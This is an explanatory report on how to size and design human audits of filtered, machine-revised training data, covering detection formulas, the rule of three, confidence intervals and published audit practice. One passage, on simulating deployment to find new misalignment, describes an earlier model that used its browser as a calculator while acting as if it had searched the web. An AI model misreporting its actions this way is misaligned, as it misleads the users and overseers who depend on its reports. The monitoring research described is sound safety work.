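# Human audits of automatically filtered training data: sample sizes, sampling design and limits

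## What does a human audit of filtered revisions measure?

In a human audit of filtered training data, people read a random sample of machine-written examples and draw a conclusion about the whole collection. Some developers train language models on revisions, which are answers that a model has rewritten after criticising its own first draft. An automatic filter accepts or rejects each revision, and the accepted ones (the accepted pool) become training data. Some bad revisions pass the filter, and an audit of the pool measures the bad-acceptance rate, which is their share of the pool.

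People read samples because the pools are too large to read in full. For the medical model in *Sage-Med* (2026), automatic checks reduced 87.4 million candidate records to an estimated 69.6 million. At one minute per record, a reader working 2,000 hours a year would need about 580 years to read the remaining records. Even 100,000 revisions would take most of a working year at that pace, and a careful judgement on a long answer usually takes more than a minute.

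### How a revision dataset is made

The method comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic that aimed to train a harmless assistant without human labels of harmful answers. The researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The model wrote a draft, criticised it under one of 16 written principles picked at random, and rewrote it to remove the harm. It did the criticism and rewriting four times per prompt, producing about 731,000 revisions from 182,831 prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds and on ordinary helpful answers.

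Bai and colleagues don't describe a filter between revision and training. They read samples and found that the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, though the revisions were generally less harmful than the drafts. Crowdworkers compared answers from the finished models, which tests the outcome of training but doesn't show how many of the 731,000 revisions were bad.

More recent pipelines add a scoring step. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's model Claude drafts a response, then rewrites it with the relevant section of the company's written principles in view. Leaving out this rewrite raised the trained model's rate of misaligned behaviour in test dilemmas to 19%, nineteen times the rate with the full pipeline. For a related set of synthetic documents, Claude also scores each rewritten document for consistency with the principles, and the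 developers filter by that score. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) follows the same design, with one model writing, rewriting and scoring. An advice transcript needed at least 9 out of 10 for alignment and 8 for realism, and 4,000 scenarios yielded 1,960 records. Many of the losses had little to do with the quality of the rewritten answer, such as when the model refused to draft a prompt or a stock phrase appeared too often.

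Other developers arrange the steps differently. *GR-SAP* (2026) uses a safety classifier to flag unsafe answers, then revises them instead of discarding them. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) alternates rewriting with checks by a judge model (a language model that marks answers as good or bad), and the judge's verdict determines when the rewriting stops. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a larger model to criticize and revise a smaller model's draft, then train the smaller model on the whole sequence without human annotation.

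Human checks on such data range from substantial to none. The speech-transcript pipeline in *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026) labels middling items "human review" but sends them to automatic refinement instead. In *Constitutional adapters*, the developers read a pilot sample by hand before fixing the score thresholds. They also report manual review of random samples, but that statement gives no sample size or result. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), which kept 2,871 of 4,413 machine-written task records, validated its judge model against a second model on 100 records. The two agreed on 91% of them, but this reveals little about mistakes that both models make. *QUEST* (2026) comes closer to an audit in the sense used here. Ten people inspected 100 tasks with checkable answers, and five people inspected 100 open-ended ones, all drawn at random from the final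 training set of a research agent.

### The two-by-two table

Every revision is either good or bad, and the filter either accepts or rejects it. In an example dataset of 120,000 revisions, 10,000 are bad, and the filter rejects 90% of the bad ones and accepts 90% of the good ones.

| | Filter accepts | Filter rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good revisions | 99,000 | 11,000 | 110,000 |
| Bad revisions | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
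| Total | 100,000 | 20,000 | 120,000 |

The bad-acceptance rate is 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1%. The filter's overall accuracy is 90%, the share of all 120,000 revisions that it sorted correctly. It let through 1,000 of the 10,000 bad revisions, or 10%. An audit of the accepted pool covers only the first column of figures, so it can estimate the bad-acceptance rate but not the other two percentages, which also require a sample of the rejected pool.

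*VisionFoundry* (2026) provides a real table of this kind for machine-made questions about images. The developers checked all 140 candidates from one production run by hand. The filter kept 99 good items and 1 bad one, and rejected 10 good items and 30 bad ones. Its accuracy was 92.1%, its bad-acceptance rate was 1% (1 of the 100 items kept), and it let through 3.2% of the bad items (1 of 31).

Papers use inconsistent terms for these quantities. *VisionFoundry* calls the 3.2% a "false accept rate", meaning the share of all bad items that were accepted. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) uses "false-accept rate" for the share of accepted items that are bad. Native speakers judged 73.1% of its automatically accepted translations valid, which leaves a rate of 26.9%. Only the second usage matches the bad-acceptance rate, so the *VisionFoundry* figure comparable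 to 26.9% is 1%, not 3.2%.

The more accurate of two filters can accept a larger share of wrong answers. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), models reviewed 100 answers to olympiad mathematics problems, 52 of them correct. The model that had written the answers rejected 85% of the wrong ones but also 35% of the correct ones. A model from another family rejected 56% and 2%. Used as filters, the first model would have sorted 75 answers correctly and the second 78. But 7 of the 41 answers accepted by the first model would have been wrong (17%), compared with 21 of the 72 accepted by the second (29%).

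The bad-acceptance rate also depends on what goes into the filter. Suppose the number of bad revisions in the example doubles to 20,000 out of 120,000, perhaps because the prompts have become harder, and the filter works as before. It accepts 2,000 bad revisions and 90,000 good ones. The bad-acceptance rate rises from about 1% to 2.2%, while the filter's accuracy stays at 90%. An audit result from one batch therefore may not hold for the next, even if the filter is the same.

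The general relation is simplest in odds. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, write p for the share of wrong items before filtering, φ for the chance that the filter keeps a correct item, and ψ for the chance that it keeps a wrong one. It follows that

odds of bad to good after filtering = p/(1 − p) × ψ/φ.

In the example, the odds before filtering are 1 to 11 and ψ/φ is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, so the odds after filtering are 1 to 99. The same relation can be used to estimate ψ/φ from the odds before and after filtering. In *PADMÉ* (2026), a dataset for testing judges of AI agents, the share of labels that matched a human majority vote rose from 73.3% before filtering to 84.6% after. If the majority vote is right, the filter kept wrong labels at about half the rate of correct ones, so it separated them much less well than the filter in the example.

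A test set with equal numbers of good and bad items cannot by itself give the share of bad items in a real accepted pool, because that share also depends on how many of the incoming items are bad. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports a blinded human check of 200 cases, half valid and half invalid, in which the automatic verifier wrongly accepted 2% of the invalid cases and wrongly rejected 2% of the valid ones. At those error rates, about 0.2% of the accepted pool would be bad if one-twelfth of the incoming items were bad, rising to about 16% if nine-tenths were.

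How much a given rate matters for training is a separate question. Feng and colleagues prove, for an idealised two-way classification task with unlimited data, that the trained model stays perfectly accurate as long as p is below 1/(1 + ψ/φ), the point at which half of the accepted items are wrong. By that result, a rate of 1% would be harmless. But the theorem concerns average accuracy, so it provides little assurance about a rare and dangerous type of request on which most of the accepted examples might be bad.

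### Three categories in one pool

The 1% in the example is an average over requests of very different kinds.

| Category of request | Accepted revisions | Bad | Bad-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80,000 | 400 | 0.5% |
| Borderline | 15,000 | 300 | 2% |
| High-risk | 5,000 | 300 | 6% |
| All | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |

High-risk requests make up 5% of the pool and contain 30% of the bad revisions. A random sample of 300 from the whole pool would include about 15 high-risk requests, of which only one, on average, would be bad. Such differences between groups occur in practice and are sometimes larger. In the Indic translation audit, judged validity averaged 73.1% but ranged from 46.6% for Tamil to 95.9% for Nepali.

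### What counts as bad

These rates can be interpreted only if someone has written down what makes a revision bad. In earlier work, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless answer, which probably rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For *Constitutional AI*, they told workers that if two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that engages with the request and explains its objection. This change in instructions would turn an evasive revision from good to poor.

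The error rate can depend heavily on what counts as bad. Reviewers of the Nepali translations edited 60.3% of them but still judged 95.9% valid, so the error rate is 60.3% if needing an edit counts as bad, and 4.1% if only translations not judged valid do. In *X-Coder* (2026), people checked 150 synthetic programming tasks and found that 90.0% were well defined, 87.3% had a correct solution and 87.3% had correct test outputs. If failing any one of these three criteria makes a task bad, between 12.7% and 35.4% of the sample is bad, depending on how far the failures overlap.

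The standard also needs a rule for doubtful cases. For *SynthAVE* (2026), a set of machine-made labels for products in online shops, an expert reviewed 400 labels, overturned 12 and was unsure about 6. The error rate is 3.0% if unsure cases count as good and 4.5% if they count as bad. Reviewers who choose the rule after seeing the results can move the error rate towards the one they hoped for. The annotators for *QUEST* worked through a small shared set of examples beforehand to align their criteria, which is a sensible precaution but does not rule out errors of judgement.

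### Random sampling and confidence

In the simplest kind of random sampling, every item has the same chance of selection. An auditor numbers the accepted revisions from 1 to 100,000 and uses a random number generator to select the sample. The first 300 revisions in the file would be a poor sample because neighbouring items often come from the same source of prompts.

The list from which the auditor draws, called the sampling frame, determines what the result describes. *From Procedures to Permissions* drew its 100 records before filtering, so even a human reading of them would have described the raw output, not the training set. *Sage-Med* put its retained pool through a further selection step, so a sample from all 69.6 million records would not describe the data in any particular stage of training. The safest list is the final training file, frozen before the draw. If training repeats some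 items, the auditor must also decide whether to count each item once or each time it appears.

Even with a perfect list, the number of bad revisions in a random sample varies by chance. A sample of 300 from the example pool contains three on average, but could easily contain one or five. Auditors therefore report a range with a confidence level. *SynthAVE* reports a 95% interval of 1.3% to 4.7% around its 3.0% estimate. The 95% means that if auditors drew many samples in the same way and computed a range from each, about 95 in 100 of those ranges would contain the true rate. The range accounts only for chance in sampling, not for reviewers' mistakes, a faulty list or the make-up of the sample. The *SynthAVE* sample was fixed at 100 labels on which a panel of judge models was unanimous and 300 on which it was divided, so the 3.0% applies to that mixture.

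### Detecting, estimating and deciding

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) observes that there is no widely adopted method for deciding how many items need human review. The decision is difficult partly because the number depends on the audit's purpose.

Some audits are designed to detect bad revisions, which means finding at least one if the pool contains more than some small share of them. One clear case is enough, and it can be valuable in itself. The *X-Coder* reviewers traced 94% of the wrong test outputs to one fault, tasks whose tests expected an empty output, and the developers added a simple rule to remove it. Other audits are designed to estimate the bad-acceptance rate within a range narrow enough to be useful. Finding three bad revisions in a sample of 300 shows that bad revisions exist, but the rate could still be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

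To decide whether to train on the pool, the auditor needs a rule set before reading any revisions, such as passing the dataset if at most two of 300 sampled revisions are bad. Under that rule, the example pool, with its true rate of 1%, would pass about 42% of the time. A developer who considers 1% acceptable would want a different rule, a larger sample, or both.

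## How many reviews does it take to find a bad revision if there are any?

The chance that an audit detects bad revisions depends on the bad-acceptance rate, written p from here on, and on the number of reviews, n. A revision picked at random is good with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n are good is (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one bad revision is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

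The same formula underlies FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), a table from the US food-inspection service. For a 95% chance of success, the auditor sets (1 − p)^n equal to 5% and solves for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

At a rate of 1% this comes to 298.1, which the auditor rounds up to 299.

| Share of the pool that is bad | Reviews for a 95% chance of finding one | Reviews for a 99% chance | Chance that 300 reviews find one |
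|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 95% |
| 0.5% | 598 | 919 | 78% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 26% |

In every row, the sample needed for a 95% chance of finding a bad revision contains about three of them on average. A sample that averages only one would be too small, because it would contain none about 37% of the time. Rare faults take a long time to find. At five minutes per revision, 2,995 reviews take about 250 hours. The table assumes that reviewers recognise every bad revision they read. If they miss some, they need a larger sample.

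### The rule of three

After reading a clean sample, meaning one with no bad revisions, the auditor wants to know how high the rate could still be. The upper bound U is the rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − U)^n = 0.05 gives

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When U is small, ln(1 − U) is close to −U, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so U is roughly 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After 300 clean reviews, the rule gives an upper bound of 1%, and the exact figure is 0.99%.

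The rule became widely known through medicine. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credits it to a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* However, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and calls its origin unknown.

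Eypasch wanted to correct surgeons who reported keyhole operations without serious complications and inferred that the operations were safe. In the published series he chose, no patient died or lost a limb because of a major blood vessel injury. By the rule of three, the risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in the largest series and 12 in 100 in the smallest. The rule is close to the exact bound even for small samples. With 20 patients, it gives 15%, and the exact bound is 14%.

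### Why the size of the pool hardly matters

The detection formula has no term for the size of the pool. If 1% of the revisions are bad, each random pick has a 1% chance of being bad, whether the pool holds ten thousand revisions or ten million. A rule such as "review 1% of the data" therefore makes detection less likely in small pools than in large ones. In a pool of 10,000, it means 100 reviews, which would find a bad revision less than two-thirds of the time if 1% are bad. In a pool of a million, it means 10,000 reviews, far more than are needed to detect the same rate.

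Strictly, the formula describes an auditor who returns each revision to the pool and might pick it again. Real auditors sample without replacement, so every good revision they set aside slightly raises the share of bad ones among the rest. For a pool of N revisions of which D are bad, the chance of a clean sample is then

(N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1).

Statisticians call this the hypergeometric version. It gives the following numbers for a 95% chance of detection when 1% of the pool is bad.

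| Pool | Bad revisions | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 225 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 294 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 298 |
| Unlimited | – | 299 |

The correction matters only when the sample is a sizeable fraction of the pool. Auditors of small populations need it, and GAO, the US government's audit office, prints separate tables for populations of 500 and 600. For a training set of 100,000 revisions, it reduces the required sample by one review.

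### Fifty bad revisions of one kind

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 bad revisions in the example pool share one fault, such as the wrong dose of a medicine. These 50 make up 0.05% of the pool, so a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them in only about 14% of audits. In the other 86%, the reviewers would probably find some bad revisions but none with this fault.

A 50% chance of finding at least one of the 50 bad revisions takes about 1,400 reviews, and a 95% chance takes about 5,800. The simpler formula gives 5,990 for a 95% chance. The difference is noticeable because the sample is almost 6% of the pool.

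Pool size does matter if the number of bad revisions stays fixed while the pool grows. With the same 50 in a pool of a million, a 95% chance of finding at least one would take about 58,000 reviews. Adding good data to a dataset therefore makes a small cluster of bad revisions harder to find.

### Discovery sampling in financial auditing

Financial auditors face the same problem with invoices and payments. According to AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition*, they use discovery sampling when they expect errors to be rare. They choose a confidence level and the lowest error rate they would find unacceptable, and take the population size into account. If the sample contains no errors, they treat the true error rate as below that rate.

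Financial auditors' printed tables agree with the rule of three. McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* reproduces upper limits from the American accounting profession's guide to audit sampling. "Overreliance" here means trusting a company's internal checks when they fail more often than the auditor can tolerate. If no failures appear, the upper limit on the failure rate is 2.0% after 150 items, 1.0% after 300 and 0.6% after 500. One failure among 300 items raises the limit to 1.6%.

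The usual textbook interval is the observed error rate plus or minus about two standard errors. When a sample contains no errors, both quantities are zero, so the interval contains only zero and auditors need another method. A National Academies report on statistics in auditing describes how an auditor named Stringer, working with Frederick F. Stephan of Princeton University, developed a procedure that still gave a reasonable bound on the amount of money in error. It relied on the assumption that an error could overstate an item by no more than its full recorded value. Counting bad revisions requires no assumption about the size of an error, but it gives a clumsy sentence the same weight as a dangerous instruction.

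### Noticing every common kind of error

Finding one bad revision reveals little about what other kinds of error the pool contains. A developer may want to notice every kind of error above some frequency, including kinds nobody has anticipated. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) worked out a threshold for this purpose at OpenAI. They had a sample of about 700,000 responses and wanted to test whether a newly released model, GPT-5.4, showed any new kind of misaligned behaviour in real use.

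A single odd response is easy to overlook or dismiss, so the researchers assumed only that their automated search would detect a kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least m = 10 times in the sample. This raises the minimum frequency that the audit can cover. A kind of misbehaviour has a 95% chance of appearing at least once if it is common enough to appear three times on average, but that average must be about 15.7 for the same chance of appearing at least ten times.

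There may also be several new kinds, and the search could miss any of them. If each of ten kinds had a 5% chance of falling short of ten appearances, the chance that at least one did so could be as high as 50%. Williams and colleagues assumed that there were at most M = 10 new kinds and divided their total error budget, α = 5%, equally among them. Each kind could then have at most a 0.5% chance of falling short. The threshold is the smallest frequency θ for which

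P(fewer than m appearances in N responses) ≤ α/M.

At that level, a kind must appear about 20 times on average. Dividing 20 by 700,000 gives the paper's threshold of 0.00286%, or about 29 responses per million.

The search found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's traffic. If the assumptions hold, this is evidence that none occurred at or above the threshold. The assumption about the search is the weaker one, because the evidence for it is a single retrospective success. The search would have found "calculator hacking" before an earlier model's release. That model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. This behaviour was fairly common, so finding it is only weak evidence that the search would find subtler ones.

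Human reviewers can't read 700,000 responses. With 300 reviews and the same settings, the threshold would be about 6.5%. But careful readers may recognise a new kind of error after one or two examples, which would reduce the number of reviews needed. The table gives the number of reviews needed to cover every kind of error that makes up at least 1% of the pool, with 95% confidence overall, assuming there are at most ten kinds.

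| Appearances needed to notice a kind | Reviews |
|---|---|
| 1 | 528 |
| 2 | 740 |
| 10 | about 2,000 |

Covering up to ten unknown kinds takes 528 reviews if one example of each is enough, which is less than twice the 299 needed for one specified kind at the same frequency. The limit of ten is a guess, but raising it to 20 only increases the number of reviews to 597. Lowering the frequency has a much larger effect. If each of the ten kinds made up 0.1% of the pool, covering them would take 5,296 reviews, even if reviewers recognised each kind from one example.

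Even large samples are likely to miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of a million. The chance that it appears at least once is about 10%.

### What a clean sample means

A sample with no bad revisions gives an upper bound on the bad-acceptance rate, but doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the 50 wrong doses were the only bad revisions in the pool, 300 reviews would still find none of them 86% of the time. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows a useful way to report such a result. The paper tested whether AI agents could match a research result without the experimental feedback that had led to it, and none succeeded in 96 attempts. It gives an upper bound of 4.68% on the success rate at 99% confidence, and also reports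 that if the true rate were 1%, 96 attempts would produce at least one success only 61.9% of the time.

The bound is also a poor estimate of the rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses an example from Hanley's paper, in which 167 patients received a new contrast agent for X-rays and none had a serious reaction. The upper bound is 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15%. This is no evidence that the new agent is more dangerous, because even if the two were equally risky, a group of 167 patients would have no serious reactions about 78% of the time. The bound is high because the sample is small, and a developer who ranked filters by their upper bounds could be ranking them by how many revisions people had read.

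Using the bound as a cautious estimate in a further calculation can also understate a risk. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive for a metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. When they used the upper bound for the test's false-positive rate, they calculated a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. When they used their best estimate of the rate, the chance was 5.3%.

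The probability that the rate lies below the bound depends on what the auditor believed beforehand, so it need not be 95%. Suppose half of a filter's pools contain 1% bad revisions and the other half contain 0.1%. After 300 clean reviews, the chance that the auditor has a 1% pool is about 6%. If nine pools in ten contain 1% bad revisions, that chance is 37%. Winkler and colleagues show how much prior beliefs can matter for the contrast agent. If every possible risk was equally likely at the outset, there is a 95% probability that the true risk is below about 1.8%. If doctors expected a risk near that of the old agent, that upper limit falls to 0.11%.

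Even when the error rate is low, a large sample may well contain errors. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 2,995 human-written documents without a false alarm would support a claim that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, but warns that this does not predict that an audit will find zero errors. If the true rate were 0.05%, half the target, an audit of that size would find no errors only 22% of the time. A developer who accepts only error-free samples will therefore reject many datasets that meet the target.

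The calculation also requires the auditor to fix the sample size in advance and pick each revision separately. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) warns against treating pages from one bank statement as independent trials. Revisions of the same prompt pose the same problem. If an auditor picks 75 prompts and reads four revisions of each, and the four are always good or bad together, the 300 reviews give only as much information as 75. The upper bound is then 3.9%, compared with 1% for 300 revisions picked separately.

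Lonkar adds that several separate 95% bounds don't hold jointly with 95% confidence. To show with 95% joint confidence that the rate is below 1% in each of three large categories, an auditor can divide the allowed 5% chance of error equally among them. Each category then needs 408 clean reviews instead of 299.

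## How many reviews does it take to estimate the rate, and how precise have published audits been?

When an audit finds bad revisions, the developer wants to estimate the bad-acceptance rate and a range for it. If three of 300 sampled revisions are bad, the estimate is 1%. Several formulas give a range, but the most familiar one is misleading for rates this low.

### Calculating the range

The textbook formula for a 95% interval is

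p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where p̂ is the share of the sample that is bad and n is the number of reviews. It relies on the symmetrical bell curve of the normal distribution, so statisticians call it the normal interval. For three bad revisions in 300, it runs from −0.1% to 2.1%. A rate can't be negative, and the upper end is too low as well. When a sample contains only about three bad revisions on average, the number found doesn't follow a symmetrical curve. The formula also takes its margin from the observed rate, so a sample that happens to contain few bad revisions produces both a low estimate and a narrow margin.

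Suppose the true rate is 1% and many auditors each read 300 revisions. About one auditor in five finds at most one bad revision and calculates an interval that ends below 1%. The interval contains the true rate for only about 80% of the auditors, and almost all the others underestimate it.

Clopper and Pearson published a safer method in 1934, usually called the exact interval. For x bad revisions in a sample of n, its two ends are the rates that satisfy

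P(x or more bad, at the lower end) = 2.5%,

P(x or fewer bad, at the upper end) = 2.5%.

With three bad revisions in 300, the upper end is 2.9%. At that rate, the average sample would contain almost nine bad revisions, and only one sample in 40 would contain three or fewer. The lower end is 0.2%. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.025, x, n − x + 1) gives the lower end and BETA.INV(0.975, x + 1, n − x) gives the upper, where x is the number of bad revisions and n is the sample size.

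The upper bound for a clean sample comes from the same method, but with the whole 5% chance of error on one side. After 300 clean reviews, the one-sided bound is 0.99%, while the two-sided interval ends at 1.22%. Both are correct, so auditors need to state which one they are reporting.

The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. This guarantee usually makes it wider than it needs to be. For example, with 300 reviews and a true rate of 1%, the interval contains the true rate 98.9% of the time.

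Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, is a compromise. It keeps the normal approximation but calculates the margin from each candidate rate p instead of from the observed rate. The interval consists of every p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Wilson's interval never includes negative rates, and in the example it contains the true rate 96.7% of the time, but it isn't guaranteed to do so at least 95% of the time in every case. If the true rate is just under 0.06%, a single bad revision in 300 puts the whole interval above the true rate, and the interval contains the true rate only 84% of the time. The exact interval is better when a developer wants a guarantee, and Wilson's is better for showing a reasonable range on a chart.

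| Bad revisions found | Normal | Exact | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.03% to 5.4% | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| 3 in 300 | −0.1% to 2.1% | 0.2% to 2.9% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| 15 in 1,500 | 0.50% to 1.50% | 0.56% to 1.64% | 0.61% to 1.64% |
| 61 in 6,100 | 0.75% to 1.25% | 0.77% to 1.28% | 0.78% to 1.28% |

The choice of formula matters less as the number of bad revisions grows, but it can still noticeably change a published interval. *SynthAVE* reports 12 errors in 400 labels, with an interval of 1.3% to 4.7%. This matches the normal formula, whereas the exact interval is 1.6% to 5.2%.

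### Choosing a sample size

To plan an audit, the auditor picks a margin h and solves the normal formula for n:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/h².

This requires a guess at the rate p, and the table uses 1%. Its third column gives the number of reviews needed for the upper end of the exact interval to also fall within the margin, if exactly 1% of the sample is bad.

| Margin | Reviews, normal approximation | Reviews, exact upper end | Hours at five minutes each, normal approximation |
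|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 point | 381 | about 750 | 32 |
| ±0.5 points | 1,522 | about 2,300 | 127 |
| ±0.25 points | 6,086 | about 7,600 | 507 |

Under the normal approximation, halving the margin of error takes about four times as many reviews. The exact method requires about 50% more reviews than the approximation for a margin of ±0.5 percentage points, and about 25% more for ±0.25. If the pool contains 100,000 revisions, sampling without replacement reduces the number of reviews required from 6,086 to about 5,700.

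Precision depends mostly on how many bad revisions the auditor finds. For small rates, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96/√x of the estimate, where x is the number of bad revisions in the sample. With 15 bad revisions, the estimate could be off by about half its value, and with 61, by about a quarter. Getting within a tenth takes about 384, which at a rate of 1% means reading more than 38,000 revisions. Few developers need that much precision, and telling 1% from 3% requires reading far fewer revisions than telling 1% from 1.2%.

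A wrong guess at the rate also makes the margin differ from the one planned. If the auditor plans for a rate of 1% and the true rate is 2%, 1,500 reviews give a margin of about 0.7 percentage points instead of 0.5. A small pilot sample or a deliberately high guess protects against this.

### When revisions of one prompt fail together

Like the upper bound for a clean sample, these formulas assume that the auditor picks each revision separately. Reading several revisions of each prompt can save time, because the auditor has to understand each request only once. But if the model misunderstood the request in its first draft, it may misunderstand it in every rewrite.

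The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strongly revisions of the same prompt tend to fail together. It is 0 if revisions of the same prompt are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are always good or bad together. If one revision of a prompt is bad, the chance that another revision of that prompt is also bad is p + ρ(1 − p), where p is the pool's bad-acceptance rate. With p = 1% and ρ = 0.5, that chance is 50.5%.

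If the auditor reads m revisions of each prompt, n reviews give about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

separate ones. This number is the effective sample size. For 300 reviews of 100 prompts, m is 3, and with ρ = 0.5 the 300 reviews count as 300/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 150. A clean sample would then give an upper bound of 2.0% instead of 1%. If three of the 300 were bad, the exact interval would widen from 0.2–2.9% to about 0.1–4.2%.

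Reading several revisions per prompt can still be more efficient. If the second and third revisions of a prompt each take half as long to judge as the first, reviewing three revisions of each of 100 prompts takes as long as 200 separate reviews. The resulting estimate is as precise as one from 250 separate reviews if ρ is 0.1, 200 if it is 0.25 and 150 if it is 0.5. With these review times, reading three revisions per prompt is more efficient only when ρ is below 0.25.

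The m in the formula is the number of revisions per prompt in the sample, not in the pool. The *Constitutional AI* dataset had about four revisions per prompt, but a random sample of 300 of its 731,000 revisions would have less than a one-in-five chance of including two from the same prompt. Picking individual revisions at random therefore largely avoids the problem, even when the pool contains many related items.

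When an audit contains groups, the auditor can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole groups, a method called the cluster bootstrap. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, used it to test whether AI reviewers raise more objections to weaker papers. They resampled papers instead of pairs because the 900 possible pairs came from only 60 papers, 30 weaker and 30 stronger.

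Grouping doesn't always reduce precision. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RINI*, tested three ways of revising machine-written research proposals that claimed credit for ideas from earlier papers. They built 30 research cases and had three models write a total of 12 proposals for each case, 360 in all. To calculate intervals, they drew 30 cases at random with replacement, recalculated the result and repeated this 20,000 times.

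The paper's own method, also called RINI, repaired 72.2% of the 240 proposals that needed correction, with an interval of 67.8% to 76.6%. The margin is about 4.4 points, compared with about 5.7 for 240 independent proposals. One likely reason is that every case contained proposals from the same three models under the same two conditions, which made the cases more alike than random groups. For the simplest method, in which the revising model couldn't see the earlier paper, grouping widened the margin slightly, from 4.1 to 4.4 points. Because grouping can narrow or widen the margin, the auditor should measure ρ in a pilot instead of assuming a value.

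The bootstrap does not help when the sample contains no bad revisions. Every resample from 300 good revisions contains only good revisions, so the interval has zero width, as it does with the normal formula. The auditor can instead use the exact bound, with an effective sample size based on a cautious value of ρ.

### What dataset papers report

Few dataset developers follow these methods. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets, of which 314 involved human annotation or checking. Only 54 publications, or 18% of those with human annotation, gave an error rate. They gave 80 rates in total, 64 of which were based on a subset of the data.

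Klie and colleagues found that the median subset contained 200 items. They found no publication that gave a statistical reason for its sample size, and many used round numbers such as 100 or 200, or a percentage of the dataset. The median error rate was 6%. At that rate, a sample of 200 contains 12 errors, and the exact interval runs from 3.1% to 10.2%. Almost all the exact intervals they calculated for the published rates were very wide.

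Human checks were even rarer for datasets with automatic labels, which are closer to filtered revisions. Of 293 such datasets, 16 had them. Ten of the publications gave an error rate, ranging from 1.4% to 16.6% with a median of 8.55%.

The survey covers papers listed by November 2022, before most of the pipelines in this report existed, and one researcher did all the labelling. It also favours popular datasets from leading conferences, so Klie and colleagues consider their figures optimistic.

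One recommendation is to inspect at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller, and to report an interval. The minimum of 500 is based on a true error rate of 5%, for which 456 items give a margin of error of about two percentage points. That is reasonable for ordinary labels but too few for a well-filtered pool. If 5 of 500 revisions are bad, the exact interval is 0.3% to 2.3%, which is too wide to distinguish a rate of 0.5% from one of 2%.

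The survey illustrates the need for large samples with TACRED, a dataset for training models to recognise relations between people, organisations and other entities. Its creators inspected 300 examples and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%. Another team later reported about 50%, from a selection that Klie and colleagues describe as biased. A third team then inspected the whole dataset and found an error rate of 23.9%.

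Sample size can't explain the gap between 6.7% and 23.9%. For 20 errors in 300, the exact interval is 4.1% to 10.1%. If 23.9% of the labels had been wrong by the first team's standard, a random sample of 300 would have contained about 72 errors, and the chance of finding 20 or fewer is below one in a billion. The inspections must have differed in some other way, such as what they counted as an error, how many errors the reviewers noticed or how the first team picked its 300 examples. Reading 3,000 examples in the same way would probably have produced a more precise figure, but one still close to 6.7%.

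### Audits of machine-made training data

Human checks of machine-made training data go back at least to 2022. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) started with 175 tasks written by people and used the language model GPT-3 to write 52,445 instructions with example inputs and answers. Its filters removed near-duplicates and requests that a text model can't handle, but didn't test whether the answers were correct. One author then checked 200 random instructions, with one example for each.

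The newer audits cover pools that passed stricter filters. The *X-Coder* audit covered 150 programming tasks whose solutions had already passed automatic verification. In *Agent-R²*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 100 of about 4,000 synthetic office tasks, each consisting of an instruction, real files from the web and a list of scoring criteria.

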